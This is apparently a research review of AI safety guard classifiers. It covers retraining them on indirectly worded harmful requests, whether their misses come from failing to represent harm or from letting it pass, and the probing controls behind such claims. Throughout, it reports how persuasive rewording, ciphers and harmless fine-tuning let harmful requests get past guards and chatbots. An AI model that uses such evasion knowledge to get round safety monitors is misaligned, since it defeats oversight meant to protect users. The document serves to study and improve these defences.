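Karne applied the idea to Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the harmful requests for training and the other 197 for testing. Karne varied how directly each request was worded but kept the request itself and its label the same, instead of keeping the style and flipping the label. If harmful and harmless requests both appear at every level of directness, directness no longer predicts the label, so the effect on the data is much the same as flipping labels.

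Each row below uses a different fine-tuning dataset and averages three separate runs, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. OR-Bench supplied 1,350 hard negatives.

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless XSTest requests flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
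| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |

As far as anyone knows, all of these runs used correct labels, but in several the guard still learned a false rule. The harmful originals were nearly all direct or blunt, and the ordinary prompts rarely contained alarming words. The guard learned to treat those words as a sign of harm, and began to flag harmless questions like the one about killing a Python process.

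Rewriting the harmful requests at three levels solved the original problem almost completely. But all the indirect requests in the training data were now harmful, and the guard started flagging 16% of harmless requests that were phrased indirectly. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same way reduced that to 1.1%, but recall fell by nine percentage points both on the answered requests and on the 24 other test sets.

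Adding hard negatives had the most surprising effect, reducing recall from 42% to 4%. Developers use them to reduce false alarms, and OR-Bench's harmless requests look ideal for this because they touch on harmful subjects without asking for anything harmful. But these requests also tend to be indirect, and the training data had no indirect harmful requests to balance them. The guard therefore learned that an indirect request about a sensitive subject is safe.

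When the data already included harmful requests at three levels, adding the hard negatives left recall on the answered requests at about 90%, but recall on requests that use persuasive arguments, one family among the 24 other test sets, fell from 36% to under 4%. The guard could still recognise harmful requests in the style of the rewrites, which it had seen in training, but not harmful requests in other styles that resembled the hard negatives. Testing only on new requests from the same rewriting process would not have revealed this drop.

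This doesn't mean that hard negatives are a bad idea. They worked well in WildGuard's training data, where disguised requests appeared under both labels.

The training changed the guard's activations as well as its verdicts. In the original guard, indirect requests that Gemma refused lay further along the harm direction than those it answered, by 0.72 standard deviations of the scores for ordinary prompts. Training on harmful and harmless requests at three levels reduced the gap to 0.12, while training on the harmful originals widened it to 1.20. (These measurements include the requests used for training, so they probably flatter the first method.)

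Llama Guard 3 responded similarly but more strongly. Training on harmful rewrites raised its recall on the answered requests from 5% to 99%, but also made it flag 38% of indirect harmless requests. With rewrites under both labels, recall was 91% and it flagged 1.3% of indirect harmless requests. Karne did not repeat the hard-negative runs on this guard.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

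Even with rewrites under both labels, Qwen3Guard flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 0.4% before any of this training. Llama Guard 3 flagged 30%. The training data now contained every level of directness under both labels, but alarming words still appeared mainly in the harmful requests.

Karne therefore added 450 harmless requests that contain such words, again at three levels, and the rate for Qwen3Guard fell to 6.8%. Using 1,500 of them made little difference, with a rate of 6.7%. Replacing the ordinary harmless prompts with these requests reduced the share flagged on XSTest to 0.3%, but the guard then gave very high scores to 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts. The threshold had to rise above 0.999 to compensate, and recall on the answered requests fell to 40%.

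The final version keeps both kinds of harmless request and adds a penalty for changing the original guard's mind about them. For each harmless training example, the loss is:

loss = −ln p("safe") + Σ s(k) × ln(s(k) / t(k)), summed over the verdicts k

Here s(k) is the probability that the guard in training assigns to verdict k, and t(k) is the probability that the original guard assigned to it. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. With this penalty, Qwen3Guard flagged 4.8% of the XSTest requests and caught 88% of the answered indirect ones. Its recall on requests with persuasive arguments was 23%, compared with 36% without the extra data and penalty. The share of XSTest requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged fell from 30% to 13%.

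The simplest alternative to retraining is to lower the original guard's threshold. If the operator lets the original Qwen3Guard flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, its average recall on the 24 other test sets is 53%, about the same as the final version's 52%. It also flags fewer of the XSTest requests than the final version does, at 1.6%. Retraining has a clear advantage on the answered indirect requests, the style it targeted. The original guard catches only 45% of these at that threshold, and 68% even if it flags 10% of ordinary prompts.

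The advantage might be smaller for indirect requests written by people. The test requests were new to the guard, but the same model had rewritten them under the same instructions as the training requests, so the guard may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. The rewriting model also refused 29 requests, mostly about biology, so some of the most dangerous subjects are missing. All the requests are single messages in English, which leaves out conversations where the harmful aim emerges over several turns.

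## How does failing to represent harm differ from recognising it and letting it pass?

When a guard model returns "safe" for a harmful text, the miss is a representation failure if the model's activations don't encode the harmful content, and an enforcement failure if they do. Both count as misses when recall is calculated.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They call failing to represent harm a capability failure, and recognising it but letting it pass a policy failure. They argue that the two have opposite remedies, because more training on verdicts can correct a policy failure but never a capability failure. That would be useful to know before paying for more labels, but the argument assumes that training leaves the activations unchanged, and most guard training changes them.

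### Four combinations

A guard can also flag a harmful text with or without representing what makes it harmful. Suppose that a policy forbids helping people forge prescriptions, and that the guard handles English well and Welsh badly:

| | Guard flags the request | Guard passes the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations carry the harmful content** | Correct detection: the request is in blunt English, and the guard flags it for what it asks. | Enforcement failure: the request is in polite English. The activations distinguish it from ordinary pharmacy questions, but the verdict depends more on tone. |
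| **Activations don't carry it** | Lucky detection: the request is in Welsh, and the guard flags everything in Welsh. | Representation failure: the request is in Welsh, and to the guard it looks like any other Welsh text. |

Lucky detections raise recall, and only a test on harmless Welsh texts would expose them.

Studies of chatbots suggest that language can cause both kinds of failure. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to restate harmful requests in English. The models recovered the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four languages with less training data. A model that can't restate a request may well not represent it. The same models also seem to have avoided some harm by luck. Of 200 harmless answers to Chinese and Hindi requests, only 40% were genuine refusals,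 and just over half either changed the subject to language or failed in some other way.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a pattern closer to recognising harm and letting it pass. In the multilingual model it examined, the middle layers detected harm across languages, but the model refused harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others.

### What a better decision rule can fix

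The argument for different remedies starts from the fact that a guard's verdict depends only on its final activations, h. If h has the same distribution for harmful and harmless texts, any rule that flags 80% of the harmful texts will also flag 80% of the harmless ones.

Most cases are less extreme. Suppose that h can take only three values, and that half of the texts are harmful:

| Activations | Share of harmful texts | Share of harmless texts |
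|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

The best rule is to flag A. It misses half of the harmful texts and flags a fifth of the harmless ones, so its error rate is (50% + 20%) / 2, or 35%. Flagging B as well would fix some errors and add just as many.

For any rule, when the two classes are the same size:

error = ½ × (1 − recall) + ½ × false positive rate = ½ × (1 − (recall − false positive rate))

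The error is therefore smallest when the gap between recall and the false positive rate is largest. The largest gap that any rule can achieve is the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions of h, so:

least error = (1 − TV) / 2

In the example, TV is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which gives 35% again. A guard that passes everything has an error rate of 50%. Training it on better verdict data to flag A could remove 15 percentage points, but the other 35 will remain unless the activations change. A guard can thus have both a representation failure and an enforcement failure on the same kind of text.

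*Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) proves the formula, along with a version for classes of different sizes. If only 1% of texts are harmful in the example above, the rule with the fewest errors flags nothing and is wrong 1% of the time, so the version for equal-sized classes is more informative about what the activations contain.

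### Information that is present, readable or used

If the formula is taken literally, a real guard's failures almost never come from its activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard left-to-right language models give different texts different activations at the last token, for practically every setting of their parameters. They found no two texts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six real models. The main exceptions are models whose designers round off the numbers or deliberately make two texts share the same activations.

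So if every text is either harmful or harmless, the two groups of activations don't overlap, TV is 1 and the least error is zero. The rule that achieves this could be a lookup table of the activations of every harmful text, too large for anyone to write. Even the guard that handles Welsh badly has the information in this sense.

A more useful question is whether a reader of limited power could extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of permitted predictors, V. Applied to a guard, the definition is:

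usable information = (lowest average loss without h) − (lowest average loss with h)

The loss is the cross-entropy from guard training, and "lowest" means the lowest that any predictor in V can reach. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the loss without h is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.20, the linearly usable information is 0.49. A loss that stays at 0.69 means h has no linearly usable information, although a more complicated predictor might still find usable information in it.

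Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything the original does, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though it can't add information in the strict sense. A guard's layers do this when they turn a string of tokens into activations that a simple final layer can use to distinguish a threat from a joke.

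It makes most sense to define representation failure in terms of usable information. The activations carry the harmful content if a reasonably simple predictor can extract it, so whether a case counts as a representation failure depends on how simple the predictor has to be.

Information that a probe can easily read from the activations may still have no effect on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can't show whether the verdict depended on the information it detected. To show that it did, researchers have to intervene on the activations, for example by steering.

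### Harmfulness and refusal in chatbots

Zhao and colleagues did this with three chatbots, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chatbot's refusal plays much the same role as a guard's "unsafe" verdict, so their work is some of the best evidence that a model can recognise harm without acting on it.

They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input. The second comes slightly later because the software adds a few markers to show that the user's turn has ended. Without these markers, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

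At the end of the request, activations were grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the chatbot went on to answer were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. After the markers, activations were instead grouped by whether the chatbot would refuse the request. The team computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the first position and a refusal direction from those at the second.

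Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could make a chatbot refuse them. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. To tell the directions apart, the team asked the chatbots whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

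The test's two interventions differed in which tokens they changed as well as in which direction they added. The team added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect.

There also seems to be more than one harmfulness direction. For requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's direction made Qwen2 answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and subtracting an average over all categories did so 52% of the time. So a guard could represent one kind of harm well and another badly.

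Zhao and colleagues turned their findings into a detector called Latent Guard. It takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, finds the average activations of each group at the end of the request, and gives a new request the score:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way. A positive score means "harmful". The team compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on requests that each chatbot had handled wrongly, and measured how often each detector was right:

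| Chatbot | Detector | Harmful, reworded persuasively | Harmful, not disguised | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
| | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| | Latent Guard | 65.0% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| | Latent Guard | 75.0% | 54.6% | 91.6% |

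For every harmful request that Latent Guard caught, the chatbot's activations carried a readable sign of harm and the chatbot answered anyway, which fits the description of an enforcement failure. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the score below zero. This looks more like a representation failure, although another way of reading the activations might have found the harmful content.

Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar material. On texts about sexual content from OpenAI's moderation test set, the Qwen2 version classified 21.5% correctly, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Accuracy rose to 94.1% after the team added a small number of examples from the category (they mention 50) to the harmful group. Qwen2 itself had not changed, so its activations must already have contained usable information about those texts. A few labels were enough to correct the decision rule, as expected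 from the argument about remedies. However, these figures cover only unsafe texts, and moving the harmful average could also have increased false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned chatbots on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The chatbots began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. This small amount of training changed how the chatbots used information about harm without removing it. The researchers call their work an existence proof, and they didn't test larger models.

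### Can verdict labels build a missing representation?

Zhang and colleagues say that no amount of verdict data will fix a representation failure, because the activations lack the information a better decision rule would need. This is true if the activations are frozen, as when developers train only a new final layer or move the threshold. But fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too, and a very small model shows why this matters.

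Let x be a feature of the text that equals +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. The guard has one activation, h = v × x, and flags a text with probability σ(w × h). Suppose that v = 0 and w = 1. Then h is zero for every text, so the guard has a complete representation failure and gives everything a probability of 50%. Training changes w in proportion to h, as in the earlier worked example, so training w alone does nothing here, however many labels there are. But the change to v depends on x instead:

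new v = v + learning rate × (label − probability) × w × x

With a learning rate of 0.1, one harmful example changes v by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 × 1, or 0.05. A harmless example then adds almost as much, because both its error and its x are negative. After these two verdict labels, v is about 0.1 and the model has a representation it didn't have before, with h slightly positive for harmful texts and slightly negative for harmless ones.

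Real guards are less convenient, and at least three conditions have to hold:

- The text must contain the signal. If a harmful and a harmless request are word for word the same, no change to the layers will separate them.
- The guard must have enough capacity. A small model may not be able to carry out all the steps needed to decode a disguised text before it reaches its final layer.
- There must be enough varied examples. Since every text has its own activations, a guard can memorise the labels of a few hundred Welsh requests without learning any Welsh, so only its results on new requests will show whether the training worked.

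Some evidence suggests that training can restore a missing signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in chatbots while they read disguised harmful requests. One type of disguise suppressed the refusal signal, another the harmfulness signal, and a third both. The chatbot still complied even when the refusal signal was present, so these two directions can't fully explain its behaviour. With two of the three disguises, a strong harmfulness signal appeared once the chatbot started writing its harmful answer. A guard that reads answers may therefore have more information about harm than one that reads only requests.

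The team then fine-tuned the chatbots with a loss that includes this term for each harmful request:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

The two values of p measure how closely the activations line up with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the minimum the team wanted. After training, requests whose disguise had suppressed the harmfulness signal had activations like those of ordinary harmful requests. The average success rate of disguised requests fell by more than three quarters. But this loss acts directly on the activations, so the experiment doesn't show that verdict labels alone would have had the same effect.

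Karne provides more direct evidence. Retraining Qwen3Guard on rewritten requests with verdict labels also shifted the guard's activations along its harm direction, but the original guard already represented some of that content. A cleaner test would be to train a guard on verdicts alone, using a language or disguise it demonstrably couldn't read beforehand, and then check both its activations and its verdicts on new texts.

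Researchers disagree about which failure calls for more data. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recommends more or better safety data when the representation is degraded, and repairing how the model reads out the representation when it is intact. Zhang and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the remedies differ mainly in how much work they take. An enforcement failure may need only a few labels and a new decision rule. A representation failure probably needs many more labels and changes to the earlier layers, though switching to a base model that already handles the language or format may take less work.

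### How harmless training data can damage a guard

If training can build a representation, it can presumably destroy one too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The examples were harmless, but they contained no safety verdicts, so they trained the guards on a task other than classifying content.

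The team measured how well the final layer separated harmful from harmless prompts, using a Fisher score:

Fisher score = distance between the two average activations / (spread of harmful + spread of harmless)

They also gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for words that indicate a refusal:

| Guard | Fisher score, before → after | Prompts refused out of 20, before → after |
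|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.68 → 0.00 | 17 → 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 1 → 3 |
| WildGuard | 0.97 → 1.01 | 7 → 1 |

Granite appears to have lost its representation of harm entirely, and Llama Guard 3 appears to have lost some of it. WildGuard still separated harmful from harmless content internally but refused less often, which is closer to an enforcement failure. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Granite was especially fragile because it concentrates what it has learned about safety in a few directions.

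The refusal counts are weak evidence because guard models are supposed to output a verdict, not a polite refusal. The search found one refusal in 20 for the original Llama Guard 3 and a higher rate after fine-tuning, so it clearly doesn't measure how often the model flags harmful prompts.

Granite's result is also suspiciously complete. After fewer than 200 small training updates, the distance between its two averages fell from 12.19 to exactly 0.00, and the similarity between its new and old activations was 0.00. A numerical fault that set all of the final activations to zero would produce the same figures, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that harmless data can erase a guard's representation of harm.

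A separate test of WildGuard is more convincing because it used four public sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The share of prompts that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the harmless fine-tuning. When the team repeated the training with a penalty for moving the activations along the directions that had separated harmful from harmless prompts, the share fell to 3.6%, lower than for the original guard. Granite also kept most of its separation, with a Fisher score of 0.55. The penalty requires a set of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, so a guard may need some of its old labelled data to keep what it has learned, even when the new training is unrelated to safety.

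## How can one tell which of the two failures occurred?

Researchers can compare a guard's verdict on a text with what a probe detects in the guard's activations on the same text. If the probe detects harmful content but the verdict is "safe", the miss looks like an enforcement failure. But the probe may be detecting something else, such as the length of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in *Unread or Unenforced?*, and most of their work went into ruling out spurious results. Without those controls, they would have reported that both guards can read most kinds of encoded text and let the majority through. Very little of that result remained once they applied the controls.

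### One pass, two readings

The team used 100 harmful prompts from a public collection called JailbreakBench, along with its 100 harmless prompts on matching topics. Without the matching, a probe could score well just by recognising topics. They put every prompt through 19 reversible transformations: 12 ciphers and character codes, two changes to the order of the text, and five surface changes to the characters. A short fixed introduction, the wrapper, told the guard that the text was encoded. The procedure was:

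1. Fit a linear probe that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in plain text.
2. Run the guard on the transformed prompts and apply the same probe to its activations, without refitting it.
3. Read the guard's verdict from the same pass by comparing its scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

If the team had refitted the probe on transformed prompts, the probe could have relied on any difference between the two sets of scrambled text, even if the guard didn't understand them. A probe fitted on plain text has to rely on the pattern that harmful plain text produces.

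Reading the verdict from the scores is also easy to get wrong. One guard outputs two line breaks before its verdict, so when the team read the scores at the first position, it appeared to flag nothing, although it actually flagged almost everything. The team therefore checked that the two labels held nearly all the probability at the position they used. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar check on Llama Guard 3, in which the two labels held at least 99.8% of the probability on all 3,742 texts and the scores matched the guard's written verdict 99.6% of the time.

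The team tested the probe at 64 places (32 layers at two token positions) and used the one with the highest AUROC. Choosing the best of 64 makes even a useless probe look fairly good, so they kept the probe fixed, shuffled the "harmful" and "harmless" labels of the transformed prompts 200 times, and took the best of the 64 scores each time. A transformation passed if its real score was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. Of the 19 transformations, 17 passed for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard.

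### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising, in which case its accuracy says more about the probe than about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They fitted probes to a language model called ELMo to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always have tag 17, and fitted the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

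| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the neural network predicts random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang raised the network's selectivity to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy, by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10.

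This method is harder to use on guards. A control task for words works because most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. Whole prompts rarely repeat, so every probe would score about 50% when predicting random labels for new ones. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, Belinkov (2021) makes the related point that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

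Selectivity also can't detect shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But if harmful prompts tend to be longer, a probe that uses only length will beat chance on the real labels but not on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. Zhang and colleagues needed controls aimed at particular errors.

### Length, undecodable ciphers and remembered prompts

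The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Ranking the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, and the transformations preserve the difference in length. The team therefore repeated the shuffling test but swapped labels only between prompts of similar length. The prompts labelled harmful were still longer on average after this shuffling, so a probe that used only length would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Only six transformations passed this test for Llama Guard 3 and seven for WildGuard.

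Passing this test shows that the probe detects something besides length, though not necessarily harmful content. So the team looked for transformations that the guards almost certainly couldn't decode. The guards only give verdicts and can't write out the original text, so the team gave that task to a general-purpose model from the same family as each guard's base. The model for Llama Guard 3 never recovered the text from 12 of the 19 transformations, and the model for WildGuard never recovered it from 14. If the guards are no better at decoding than these models, at least ten of the 17 transformations that first passed for Llama Guard 3 and at least seven of the 12 for WildGuard were false positives.

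The team used the probe's scores on these undecodable transformations to set a floor:

floor = mean AUROC + 2 × standard deviation

Four transformations passed this test for each guard, but the cipher that gave the most striking result in the first analysis failed it. The probe had suggested that Llama Guard 3 recognised 77 of the 100 harmful prompts in that cipher and let all of them through, but the base model couldn't decode any of them. Three similar results for WildGuard, between 66 and 76 per 100, dropped out too. Such figures would show a serious enforcement failure if the guard had recognised the prompts, but a probe would produce the same figures if it picked up some surface feature of text that the guard can't understand.

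The test still had a leak, because the probe had been fitted on the plain versions of the same 200 prompts that it later scored in transformed form, and it might have memorised the labels of particular prompts. To prevent this, the team fitted the probe on half the plain prompts, tested it on transformed versions of the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

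The original figure should have looked suspicious, because a probe fitted on some plain prompts and tested on others reached only 0.935 at the same place in the guard, and transformed text shouldn't be easier for a probe to classify than plain text.

Comparing scores with the floor couldn't have revealed this error. Having seen the prompts added between 0.15 and 0.24 to the AUROC on seven combinations of guard and surface change, but less than 0.05 on the undecodable transformations. If a guard can't read a text at all, its activations contain little that the probe can use to recognise the prompt. The floor therefore hardly moved when the team recalculated it with held-out prompts, and one more transformation fell below it for Llama Guard 3, with a score of 0.706 against a floor of 0.707. That margin means nothing by itself, but the transformation's score ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the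 splits, and the average was below the score on the undecodable cipher.

The number of transformations left after each control was:

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled freely | 17 | 12 |
| Labels shuffled among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from undecodable transformations | 4 | 4 |
| Held-out prompts | 3 | 4 |

### Harmless text in the same wrapper

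These controls apply to the probe, but a guard's verdict can also mislead. A guard might flag an encoded prompt because the wrapper mentions an encoding, without decoding the prompt. To check for this, the team put harmless plain text in the same wrapper and required each guard to flag the transformed harmful prompts more often than the harmless text.

WildGuard failed on one surface transformation. It flagged 44 of the 100 harmless plain prompts in the wrapper but only 25 of the transformed harmful prompts. The team removed this transformation, which had the largest remaining count of apparent enforcement failures, at 56 per 100.

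That decision is debatable. WildGuard also flagged 45 of the harmless prompts in plain text without any wrapper, so the wrapper wasn't the cause. When the harmless prompts were transformed as well, it flagged only five of them, compared with 25 harmful ones, so it was evidently still responding to some difference between the two sets. A better reason to distrust this result is that the probe's score cleared the floor by only 0.004.

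The team also checked whether prompt length could explain the verdicts. They compared each guard with a rule that flagged the same number of prompts but chose only the longest or shortest ones. On the remaining transformations, the guards separated harmful from harmless prompts better than this rule did, by 10 to 32 percentage points.

### About eight and seven per hundred

That leaves two surface changes and one change of order for each guard. The team treats the reordering as a check because it leaves the individual words intact.

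Counting enforcement failures required a threshold for the probe. A harmful prompt counted as represented if it scored higher than 75% of the harmless prompts under the same transformation. Under one surface change, Llama Guard 3 had 8.1 enforcement failures per 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard had 6.8. With a probe that had already seen the prompts, the counts were 17 and 23. Under the other surface change, the counts were 3.3 and 4.1, and the spread across splits included zero for both guards.

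Zero is too generous a comparison, however. By design, a quarter of the harmless prompts also score above the threshold. If the harmful prompts that a guard missed looked completely harmless to the probe, about a quarter of them would still count as enforcement failures. The guards' flag rates make it possible to work out how many that would be:

| Guard and transformation | Missed, per 100 | Expected by chance | Counted |
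|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, main surface change | 17 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, other surface change | 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| WildGuard, main surface change | 29 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| WildGuard, other surface change | 25 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

WildGuard's counts are no higher than chance. Across all the remaining transformations, between 63% and 79% of harmful prompts scored above the threshold, so the probe usually did detect signs of harm, but the prompts that WildGuard missed scored above it no more often than harmless ones. On the main surface change, Llama Guard 3's count is about twice what would be expected by chance. If each of its 17 misses had an independent 25% chance of scoring above the threshold, eight or more would do so about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of enforcement failures in Llama Guard 3.

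Zhang and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because a probe that wasn't trained on the prompts will miss some harmful ones. They also warn that the probe's false positives inflate the count most where a guard flags the fewest prompts. Subtracting the expected number of false positives would have made that warning more useful.

They also looked for lucky detections, where a guard flags a prompt without representing its content. They found at most one per 100 on the remaining transformations and concluded that there was little evidence that guards react to the mere appearance of an encoding. But they used a lenient threshold and a probe trained on the same prompts. With the stricter threshold and held-out prompts, the count was between 7 and 26 per 100, so lucky detections may be fairly common.

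### Unmeasured transformations

The probe gave no reliable reading for the other 16 transformations on Llama Guard 3 and 15 on WildGuard. These include all 12 ciphers and character codes, under which neither guard flagged more than two harmful prompts in 100. The team records these misses as "unmeasured" rather than as representation failures, because a linear probe can fail to detect content that is present in the activations.

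Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, with the same sign for harmful texts and opposite signs for harmless ones, and each is positive half the time for both kinds of text. No weighted sum of the two can then separate harmful texts from harmless ones, but their product is +1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one. A guard's later layers could use a code like this even though a linear probe would score no better than chance. The information about harm might also be spread over several tokens, while the probe reads only one at a time.

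A more flexible probe could detect such codes, but it would also be better at memorising, as Hewitt and Liang found with their neural network. It would therefore need more prompts and the same controls.

The base models couldn't decode most of these texts, which suggests that the guards couldn't read them either. But a model might recognize a harmful word or two without being able to write out the whole prompt. If the team is wrong about what the guards can decode, they will tend to set the floor too high, which can only remove transformations from the results. If they used the same assumption to diagnose representation failures, a mistake would create false findings. The study therefore doesn't establish that any miss was a representation failure, although many of the misses on ciphers probably were.

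### Does the verdict depend on what the probe finds?

Even when a probe can reliably read information from a classifier's activations, that doesn't show that the classifier uses the information to reach its verdict. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on examples that all had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still read it from the models' activations.

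Zhang and colleagues propose testing for influence by removing the probe's direction, which is called ablation, but have not done it. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are:

h′ = h − (h · w) × w

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h · w = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now h′ · w = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h′ has no component along w. If removing w made the guard miss harmful prompts it used to flag, and removing random directions did not, its verdicts would seem to depend on the information the probe uses.

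Ablation is less useful for prompts that the guard missed, because the guard already labels them "safe" and removing a sign of harm should not change that. Researchers would instead need to strengthen the signal, or copy in activations from the plain version of the same prompt, and see whether the verdict changed to "unsafe". They would also need to do the same to harmless prompts, since a large enough change might make the guard flag anything.

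Removing one direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction turns h into (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it relies on the first copy and doesn't change if it relies on the second. The experimenter can't tell from either result whether the model needs y.

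This happened with small models trained to track how deeply brackets were nested. Ablating the probe's direction reduced one model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations was still 100% accurate. Jiang recommends repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two larger, pretrained models, this procedure reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Information encoded non-linearly could still remain after this procedure.

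The choice of direction is another problem. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that the recovered harm direction depends on how researchers extract the activations, so it may not be the feature that the model uses. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that detects a behaviour well can produce the opposite behaviour when added to a model. Ablating a single direction in one guard would therefore be weak evidence of which failure occurred.

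### Experiments that come close

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have removed a harmful-content direction from a guard and measured the effect on its verdicts. The steering experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* mainly tested blunt wording, and Feng and colleagues disabled components linked to the refusal shortcut.

*ConsisGuard* (2026) uses causal tracing, a way of finding the components that affect an output, to look for the parts of a guard that connect its written reasoning to its verdict. It finds that the attention heads that affect the reasoning are partly different from those that affect the verdict. This makes it plausible that a guard could reason correctly and still return the wrong verdict, but the study does not claim that these heads explain all of the guard's behaviour.

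*SafeDepth* (2026) provides some more direct evidence from chatbots. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Skipping a single later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left another 170 refusals unchanged. Later layers can therefore affect whether the model refuses, though skipping just one rarely changes the outcome.

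The clearest gap between a guard's activations and its output comes from a study of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as databases and payment services. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of records that had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. In the unsafe record, that description lacked some information. The outputs of three guards scored the unsafe record higher no more often than guessing would, which is 50% of the time, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly.

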